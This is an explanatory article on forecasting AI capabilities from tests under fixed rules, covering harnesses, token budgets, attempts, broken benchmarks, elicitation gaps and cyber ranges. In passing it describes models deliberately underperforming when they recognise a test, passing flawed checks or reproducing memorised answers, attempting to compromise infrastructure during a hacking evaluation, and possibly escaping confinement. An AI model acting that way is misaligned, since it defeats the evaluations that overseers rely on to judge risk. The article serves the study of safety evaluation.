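# Predicting future AI capabilities by testing under defined rules, and the limits of doing so

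## What it means to predict AI capabilities by testing

Predicting AI capabilities means saying, before an AI system exists or is released, what it will be able to do. The evidence usually comes from tests that developers run on existing systems under written rules. These rules fix the tasks, tools, budget, number of attempts and scoring, and how the system is confined while it works. Developers then use the scores to predict what larger or later models will do, and how systems will perform outside the laboratory, so that they can have safeguards ready in time.

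In this field, a capability is what a model can do when a competent person prompts it, gives it tools and allows it enough attempts. A propensity is what the model tends to do in ordinary use. For example, a model may be able to write malicious software but almost never do so.

### Making a language model

Most of these systems are language models. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths, called weights, until the network's output fits a very large number of examples.

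*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. During pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network. A text model predicts the next piece of a document, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that error smaller. The average error is called the loss. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Many forecasts are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that pre-training uses.

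The resulting base model has learned a great deal of information but may answer a question in a way that is far from what the user wanted. Developers correct this in post-training by training the model further on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

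The contribution of post-training to capability has changed over time. OpenAI reported in *GPT-4*, its March 2023 announcement of the model, that the model's capabilities seemed to come mainly from pre-training and that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not improve its exam results. Three years later, Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, when "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A forecaster who counts only pre-training compute now misses a good part of what raises scores.

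A language model on its own only produces output. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, returns the results to the model, and repeats this over many turns. The model and harness together are called an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026, explains that testing an agent means testing both together. A capable model may therefore do poorly on a test because its harness is poor.

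### What an evaluation is

An evaluation gives an AI system an input and applies a rule to the output to decide whether the system succeeded. Anthropic uses "task" for a single problem with defined inputs and success criteria, "trial" for one attempt at a task, and "grader" for the code, model or person that scores the output. Testers run several trials of each task because a model's output varies between attempts.

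Graders can examine the transcript, which is the full record of what the system wrote and did, or the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. For example, an agent that books flights may end its transcript by saying that the booking is complete, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets researchers compare one system with another. Its score always depends on the test's rules, which can count a good result as a failure. Anthropic gives an example from τ2-bench, which simulates customer service. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked it as a failure.

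Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities cannot let a model attack a real power grid to find out whether it could. They instead set proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that should require the same skills. How well the results predict the real capability depends on how closely the proxy matches the real task.

### Three different predictions

Talk of "predicting capabilities" covers at least three activities, and the evidence for one of them often does little for the others.

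A developer may want to predict how a larger model will score if it is built by the same method as smaller ones, with almost nothing changed except scale. The developer trains a series of small models, fits a formula to their results and extends the formula to the larger scale. OpenAI did this to forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Governments and the public more often ask what the next generation of models will do, whichever laboratory makes it. Competing developers constantly change their methods and keep many details secret, so forecasters cannot hold the method constant and instead extrapolate from past progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale of capability and finds that the best of them improved by 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Such a projection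 assumes that new methods will keep arriving at about the same rate as before, but does not require knowing what they will be.

The remaining kind of prediction is about how a finished model will behave after release. Anyone with access can already test the model, so the uncertainty is about the users, tools, permissions and incentives it will encounter. The prediction also depends on propensity, or what the model tends to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a demonstration of ability gives little evidence by itself of when a system will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

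OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss, but it could not have used that forecast to predict what a rival would build two years later or how people would use GPT-4. Similarly, months of careful testing on a finished model produce knowledge about that model, but any statement about its successor is an inference.

### The argument for prediction

In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI called the accurate prediction of future capabilities "an important part of safety" and complained that the subject received far too little attention. One reason for a developer to forecast capabilities, rather than wait and test the finished model, is that some precautions, especially security against theft, take a long time to build. Another is that certain models might be unsafe even to create. A thief could steal a dangerous model from a poorly defended company before its release, and a model able to break out of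 its confinement could do harm during internal use.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reconstructs the usual procedure from the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Evaluators first work out how future systems could cause harm, then identify precursor capabilities, which are weaker or partial skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. They design proxy tasks for these precursors and try to get the current model to perform them. If it succeeds, the developer stops development or deployment until adequate precautions are in place. Company policies usually tie this last step to capability thresholds, which are levels of capability that trigger stronger safeguards.

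Behind the procedure stands an argument with four premises:

1. Measurement: a test under fixed rules measures what a model can do.
2. Regularity: scores change in a regular way with things that someone can measure, such as training compute or the passage of time.
3. Precursors: before a model acquires a dangerous capability, tests will detect a precursor of it.
4. Lead time: the warning comes early enough for the developer, or a government, to act on it.

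Suppose a company worries that a future model could break into well-defended computer networks without human help. It chooses finding known flaws in small programs as the precursor skill, and its current model fails a test of that skill. If the measurement premise holds, the model really lacks the skill. If regularity holds, the company can estimate how much further it can scale before the skill is likely to appear. If the precursor premise holds, no model will break into well-defended networks while still failing on small programs. If the lead time is a year, the company has a year to secure its systems after a model first passes the test.

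None of these has to hold every time. A forecast that is right nine times in ten is still a good guide to when a company should start spending on security, provided the company can recover when the forecast is wrong. Much of the disagreement about prediction is about whether such a recovery is possible.

### The opposing case

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart wrote their critique at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. In a second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (December 2024), they begin by distinguishing between testing existing models, which evaluators can interact with, and forecasting future models, whose abilities evaluators must infer. They also distinguish misuse by people from harm by a system that acts on its own in ways nobody intended.

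When a model completes a task, it shows that it can do that task, so the result sets a lower bound on its capabilities. If it correctly answers 60% of a sample of questions from a standard cybersecurity set, evaluators can expect about the same score on other questions from that set, but real tasks aren't drawn from such a set. In principle, testing could also settle whether a current model helps criminals, if the evaluators are better than the criminals at drawing out its abilities. They might be, if they can use and further train a version that has had no safety training, while outsiders get only restricted access. They would lose that advantage if the model's weights leaked.

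They argue that testing cannot put an upper bound on a model's abilities, which challenges the premise that tests measure what a model can do. A failed test may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the evaluators did poorly at elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance out of it. They cite CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. With a better harness from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

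Evaluators could not tell from the original 5% how far it was below the ceiling. That is enough to support the objection, even if the example counts more against careless elicitation than against testing itself, since a better-equipped team found the ability in the same year. The objection has less force for misuse, where evaluators only have to find what an attacker could find, than for a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human knows how to elicit. Such a system might also perform badly on purpose when it recognises a test. Further training can sometimes reveal the hidden ability, but only where people can supply examples of the skill, which they cannot do for attacks that humans have not yet invented.

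Measurement can also fail earlier, when evaluators choose what to test for. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model, trained partly on genetic data, that identifies a biological threat its testers never thought of. Better elicitation would not help, because there would be no test for that threat.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that when it comes to predicting capabilities, "Until we go train that model, it's like a fun guessing game for ..." Barnett and Thiergart quote him to support their claim that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, and sometimes not even then. His remark is compatible with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss from the same year, because loss is an average over a great deal of text and cannot be used to tell whether a model can do a particular task. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement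 that some capabilities were still hard to predict.

Regularity also depends on keeping track of everything that raises scores. Changes in architecture, data and training method are harder to measure than compute, and any of them can spoil a formula fitted to earlier models. The introduction of reasoning models seems to have disrupted at least one forecasting method in this way. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes judges that compare transcripts from pairs of models, taken from benchmarks that have become too easy to separate the models by score. The method worked consistently well for coding and cybersecurity. In mathematics and science, it failed to improve on a simple baseline in four of ten periods, and the failures of early 2025 coincided with the first reasoning models. The judges underestimated those models' ability in mathematics, which is a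 worse error in a safety forecast than overestimating it.

Barnett and Thiergart object to the precursor premise because a skill gives warning of a dangerous capability only if that capability cannot arise without it. They accept that some sequences are likely, such as a model managing basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they argue that nobody has a rigorous way to establish such an order in advance.

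*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) offers a little evidence on the other side. It tracked five versions of Pythia, a family of small public language models, through snapshots of their training. The capability it studied was copying, which means predicting a random sequence better the second time it appears. The precursor was a mechanism, already known to underlie copying, by which part of the network attends to the preceding piece of text. The precursor never appeared after the capability. In four of the five models, it also gave an earlier warning than the best possible threshold on the loss, although the researchers' registered prediction about the size of the lead was wrong. The same order held in two generations of OLMo, an unrelated family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

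So precursors exist, at least for copying in these models. But the researchers knew where to look because earlier work had explained how copying arises. An evaluator worried about autonomous cyberattacks has no comparable explanation to start from.

The objection to the premise about lead time is that even a genuine precursor is useless if it appears too late. If a precursor appears at one and a half times the compute of the last model tested, and the dangerous capability at three times, a developer that tests only after each fourfold increase will pass both before its next test. More frequent tests would solve this problem, but they would not help where a common cause, such as a new training method or a better harness, produces the precursor and the dangerous capability at the same time. A limit on compute does not guarantee a gap between them either, since better algorithms can raise capability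 without more compute.

A late warning is more dangerous for some kinds of risk than for others. If a developer discovers only after training that its model could be misused, it can still decline to release the model, provided nobody steals it first. A system that might act against its developer's intentions may become dangerous during training or internal use, before anyone has run the final tests. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can mark the latest point at which a developer must act, but should not be the only trigger for precautions.

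In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and defend them before independent experts, and halting development if the defence is inadequate. This puts the burden of proof on those who rely on forecasts. A record of successful forecasts would be the natural way to meet that burden, but Barnett and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that no such record existed, and that there might be too few generations of models left to build one before dangerous models arrive.

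## How the rules of a test shape its score

A record of successful forecasts would list predicted scores alongside the scores that models later achieved. To judge such a record, readers need to know how much the model and the rules of the test each contributed to a score.

The rules of a test can greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, its newest benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports headline scores for the same model of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

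ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and must work out the controls and the goal by playing. *Schema* (2026) explains that later levels of a game combine the mechanics of earlier ones into harder puzzles, so a player who forgets how the first level worked is at a disadvantage on the fifth.

### The harness

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so any information it has about earlier moves must come from the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and, when the conversation grows long, replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction.

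ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
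| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The Standard results alone suggest that Astra's success depends heavily on how long it thinks, while the Provider Adapter results suggest that thinking time hardly matters. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

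The 99.9% is also the best of six results. A tester who had committed in advance to maximum effort would have reported 98.6%. The difference is trivial here, but picking the best result afterwards can inflate a score considerably when results vary more from run to run.

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a more permissive harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and model the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, and does not compare them with its human results because the human testers had no code interpreter.

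### Why testers keep the rules fixed

Much of the news coverage of Astra's launch compared its score of 99.9% in a new harness with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored in the Standard harness. The technology site TNW printed the same comparison, then corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Of the 92-point difference in the news coverage, about 55 points came from the new model and 37 from the new harness.

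Measuring progress therefore requires keeping the rules fixed, but the same rules do not suit every model equally well. OpenAI complained in July 2026 that ARC Prize's generic harness left out features its models had been trained to rely on. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when Nvidia built a different harness for it. Models may rank differently under one fixed harness than they would if each used the harness that suits it best.

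ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. It accepts that a model's performance with its own provider's features is a separate question, and will now publish both results. Forecasters also need both, because results from the unchanged harness show a trend and results with the provider's features give a closer estimate of what the latest model can do.

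### The choice of tasks

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that only the organisers run, and 55 private games for a competition. Developers can study the public games and, deliberately or not, train on them, so the organisers hold the others back. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, compared with its headline score of 7.8%. Either the public games are easier or the model benefited from leaked information about them, but we can't determine which from the two scores.

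In the competition on the private games, entrants' systems run on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours, without a network connection. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53 under those conditions. This score is not comparable to Astra's 62.7%, because the games, the hardware and the time allowed all differ.

The number of tasks matters too. On a test with twelve tasks, each one counts for more than eight percentage points, so a few unusual tasks can create or hide a trend.

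### Budgets

A model's budget is usually set in tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of raising this budget. The team works mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The team ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with budgets well above the usual ones. Each model could revise and resubmit its answers.

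The benchmarks were FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) and HealthBench (medical conversations). The table gives the average gain in percentage points from a larger budget, from repeated submissions within one run, and from splitting the same total budget across ten separate runs and counting the best.

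| Benchmark | Usual budget → larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from ten separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
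| HealthBench | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

Raising the budget above its usual level improved scores by about twelve points on two of the five benchmarks. It made almost no difference on the other three, although two of those, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro, already had generous budgets. Gains also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the spread around the average gain was 11 points, nearly as large as the gain itself.

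A low budget can distort comparisons between generations of models even when every model gets the same amount. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while most of the later ones kept solving more problems as the budget grew. A test that stopped every model early would therefore have understated the newer models' lead. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range and publishing the whole curve of score against budget.

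A cap of $25,000 per run would have widened the 37-point gap between Astra's scores in the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. It would have cut short every Standard run, since each cost more than $26,000, but no Provider Adapter run, since each cost less than $23,500.

### Attempts

Testers often report "pass@k", the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of independent attempts, then

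pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k.

Suppose a model breaks into some system in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, its pass@10 is about 40%, and its pass@30 is about 79%.

Published security tests differ in how many attempts they give a model, according to *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI used 12 for its o3 and o4-mini models, Anthropic used 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the British and American government institutes used 10 for OpenAI's o1. With those numbers of attempts, our imaginary model would score 46%, 79% and 40% respectively, with no difference in ability.

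The right number of attempts depends on the situation the test is meant to represent. An attacker who has copied a program to their own computer can try to break it as often as they like, while one guessing at a login page can be locked out after several failures. Wei and colleagues call the second kind of environment "stateful" because earlier actions have permanent effects, and they allow only one attempt in it.

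Counting the best of several attempts also assumes that somebody can recognise the best one. In the British experiment, resubmitting added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model was told after each submission whether it was right, but 9.3 points when it had to judge for itself. A hacker often has this feedback, because it is obvious when an intrusion has worked, but a patient who asks a medical question does not.

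### Scoring, and what happens when it is wrong

Even when a test is scored without error, the score depends on the formula used. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out a formula that divides a human baseline, near the median, by the number of actions a player takes on each level, and squares the result. If the baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 40, the model scores 25% for the level, whereas a simple count of completed levels would give it full marks.

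The formula also lowers human scores, because it penalises wasted moves. Humans can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score only about 48% on the public set. A model that scores 48% has therefore done about as well as an average person on this measure, and its score should not be read as the share of games it solved.

Scorers can also be wrong, and two audits by OpenAI found that this was common on the most widely used programming tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from public software projects. For each problem, the model gets the project's code and a description of a bug, and must write a fix. The fix counts only if it passes a set of automated tests that the model cannot see.

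OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required the repair to be written in a particular way. For example, one problem required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair under any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

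The 59.4% is the share of faulty problems among those OpenAI examined. OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with, and faulty problems are likely to be common among those, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could pass any of them honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and progress may have seemed to slow because models were approaching the limit of the test.

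Models did pass some of the faulty problems, but this makes matters worse, because they apparently relied on answers from their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the task did not mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the software's developers had introduced such a setting around version 4.1, so the answer, or something close to it, was evidently in its training data.

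Researchers call this contamination. To look for it more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so given only a task's identification number. Contamination raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, so a reader can't tell from a score of 80% alone whether either error affected it.

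OpenAI had some interest in explaining away its models' remaining failures, but it had also helped create the benchmark, and the evidence of contamination casts doubt on its models' successes. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

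Some of these tasks had the opposite problem from the ones above, with tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

Models must have passed many broken tasks. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, a model that passes only sound ones can score at most 72.6%. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least 7.7 points of its score came from broken tasks, or at least 14 points by the engineers' count. Some of those passes may have been good repairs that happened to fit a bad test, but we can't tell from the score alone.

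Better task design can reduce these problems. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, asked for research on capability tests. It required new benchmarks to include a private set of tasks, so that testers could measure the difference between public and private scores. It also required full documentation of the model, harness and prompts.

### Elicitation

In elicitation, the tester searches for the rules under which a model does best, instead of holding the rules fixed as in the tests described so far. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim as finding the score that a motivated bad actor could reach by putting comparable effort into further training, prompting or extra computation. The elicitation gap is the difference between that score and the one the tester obtained.

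*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gaps. To compare techniques that had been tested on unrelated benchmarks, it converted each improvement into an equivalent amount of training compute. If a technique lets a model trained with compute *C* reach a score that would otherwise have required compute *C′*, the technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is *C′/C*.

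Toolformer, for example, was a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used more than 20 times as much training compute. Teaching it to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training. Asking a model to reason step by step improved its results on many benchmarks as much as increasing its training compute more than ninefold would have. This needed no extra training, but each answer took about ten times as much computation.

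Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. These figures are rough, because they come from other people's published results and many of the gains applied only to a narrow kind of task. They are also dated. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so forgetting to ask for them would lower a model's score less today.

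The gap hasn't closed, however. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the same public games before and after a change of settings. OpenAI's engineers hadn't understood why a model that could solve open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple puzzles, so they looked at how the harness handled its memory.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

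OpenAI has a commercial reason to show that its models are better than a public test suggests. But ARC Prize later found the same kind of effect when it ran Astra itself, on games that OpenAI did not control.

Attackers can make similar improvements without a company's resources. Wei and colleagues gave an openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, security exercises that require finding a hidden piece of text. They let it make more attempts, take more turns, rewrite its own instructions after a failure, train on its own successful solutions, and redesign the workflow of its harness. They gave it no outside knowledge or help from a stronger model. They could raise its success rate by more than 40% relative to the starting point with only eight hours of computation on one advanced chip.

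When a model's score depends on the test setup, so does any forecast based on that score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one.

### What success and failure can prove

A model has a capability if it can succeed with some combination of prompt, tools, budget and number of attempts, so one success proves the capability. A failure shows only that one combination did not work, and an unlimited number of others remain untested.

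A success proves less than it appears to if an incomplete repair passed a weak test or the model reproduced the answer from its training data. A tester can check for both problems by examining a single record, but can't check every possible way of prompting a model.

As failures accumulate, testers can put a tighter upper limit on a model's true success rate. Suppose a model makes 60 independent attempts at a dangerous task and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. More generally, after *n* failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, which gives 5% for 60 failures.

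A success rate just under 5% could still be dangerous. If the true rate is 1%, a tester has about a 55% chance of seeing no successes in 60 attempts, but a criminal who made 1,000 attempts could expect about ten. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the tester would need about 300 attempts without a success, and to reach 0.1%, about 3,000.

This calculation applies only to the tasks and the harness in the test. It also assumes that the attempts are independent, but a fault in the harness can make them all fail for the same reason. In one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, no advanced model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's harness, which kept its memory intact. Thousands more failed attempts in the official harness would have kept lowering the upper limit on the success rate, but that limit would not have applied to the model with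 its memory intact.

### Can strong elicitation make failure informative?

Developers can reasonably reply that they don't need to try everything, but only to try harder than any likely attacker and leave a margin for what they missed. Davidson and colleagues proposed such a "safety buffer" in 2023, with protective measures that begin below the level of capability believed to be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among leading AI companies, recommends leaving room for better techniques. It also advises testing versions of a model with fewer safety restrictions, so that testers don't mistake a refusal for inability.

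Suppose a developer considers a score of 50% on some test dangerous. A safety margin of 15 points would have covered the average gain from larger budgets in the British experiment, but not the 25 points that GPT-5.6 Sol gained from two settings, the 29 points between harnesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or the 37 points for Astra. A margin of 40 points would have covered all of these, but then only a score below 10% would count as safe. Even with that margin, GPT-4 Turbo would have counted as safe when it scored 5% on a security test, and it scored 71% after Google improved its harness.

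These examples are a somewhat unfair test of the reply, because each started with a simple harness and so shows what weak elicitation misses. People are also more likely to publish a dramatic improvement than a month of work that improved nothing. A better test would start with strong elicitation and see whether more effort still makes a difference.

McFadyen and colleagues come closest to doing this, and their results are mixed. On SWE-bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points, which suggests that the models had reached a limit, at least in that harness. About 30% of the tasks were broken, however, so the benchmark may account for part of that limit. On HealthBench, increasing the budget helped just as little. But when the researchers spread the same total budget over ten separate runs, the share of conversations on which at least one answer passed rose from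 50% to 78%.

Ten models attempted 71 security exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit, so their scores are only a lower bound on what they can do.

So the reply works best when testers can specify whom they are worried about. If the concern is an amateur with a few thousand dollars, a team of specialists can spend far more than that and try several kinds of elicitation, and their failure would be some evidence that the amateur would fail too. The reply works less well if the concern is a government, or anyone who obtains the model's weights and can keep improving its performance for years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance, and that how much effort is appropriate is an open question.

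Developers also have to update the margin as models and techniques change. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating a result as valid for a limited time, because people often discover better techniques within months of a model's release. A margin measured on one generation of models may not fit the next, either. In the British experiment, newer models generally gained less than older ones from separate runs, but they gained more from a large budget on the hardest mathematics. A developer who reused last year's margin could therefore allow too much for separate runs and too little for a large budget on such problems.

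## What testing in a closed environment leaves out

Testers deliberately leave out parts of a real attack. Their proxy tasks run on isolated machines, with simulated targets and a harmless goal in place of the harmful one. A safety margin for weak elicitation allows for what an attacker could add with better tools or a bigger budget, but not for these omissions.

In cybersecurity, the usual proxy task is a capture-the-flag challenge. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains, the tester gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that some secret information, the "flag", is on another machine. The model has to break in and retrieve the flag, which has no value outside the test.

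### What each substitution removes

A model tested on a machine with no connection to the open internet can't download a tool it lacks, read about a newly published flaw or contact anyone. A human attacker can do all three, which is why the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used to allow internet access in its cybersecurity tests.

A simulated network usually has nobody guarding it, but a real company may have staff and software that notice an intruder, cut off the connection and change the passwords.

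Testers also replace real users with a fixed list of prompts or a second AI model that plays the user. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a partner. Each message looks harmless, so a test that scores single messages would miss the scam.

Long periods are harder to simulate. Real intruders can work for weeks, but most tests end after a few hours or days, so they can't show effects that build up slowly, such as one agent using what another left behind a month earlier.

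Some differences between a test and ordinary use make a model look more dangerous in the test. To measure the most a model can do, testers often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the released product. OpenAI measured how often one model tried to compromise infrastructure during a hacking evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). A test can therefore exaggerate the danger from a released product. The same test can also understate the danger from a thief who has the model's weights and an internet connection.

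Testers have to trade safety against realism. In some of Anthropic's experiments, a second language model simulates the result of every command, so nothing the tested model does can hurt anyone. But the test result depends on how well the second model imitates a computer network. Having the tested model attack an actual company would leave much less to guess about how it performs in a real attack, but could damage the company.

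### "The Last Ones"

AISI's "The Last Ones" shows how large that inference can be, even for a careful and fairly realistic test. It is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, modelled on a company's internal network. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. McFadyen and colleagues describe an attack of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones and spread over several machines. The agent has to explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar programs work. It gets a standard set of hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens, and its harness uses compaction on long attempts.

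Capture-the-flag challenges mostly test one skill at a time, so a model can do well on them without being able to carry out a whole attack. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones".

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so AISI expected that it would have scored higher with more tokens.

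A month later, AISI tested a newer snapshot of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished the same range in six of ten attempts, up from three. On its own, that rise is weak evidence of improvement. If the two snapshots were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time by chance. But the newer snapshot also finished AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which the earlier one had never done.

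The two snapshots also caused confusion outside AISI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that some commentators thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They were relying on tests of an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. A test result therefore applies only to the snapshot tested, and a developer that keeps training a model after testing it has to infer how the later snapshot would have scored.

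Another weakness of long simulated attacks is that testers learn about the later steps only if the model gets through the earlier ones. AISI built the "Cooling Tower" range to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. When Mythos Preview failed on this range earlier, it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the industrial part, so testers learned very little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

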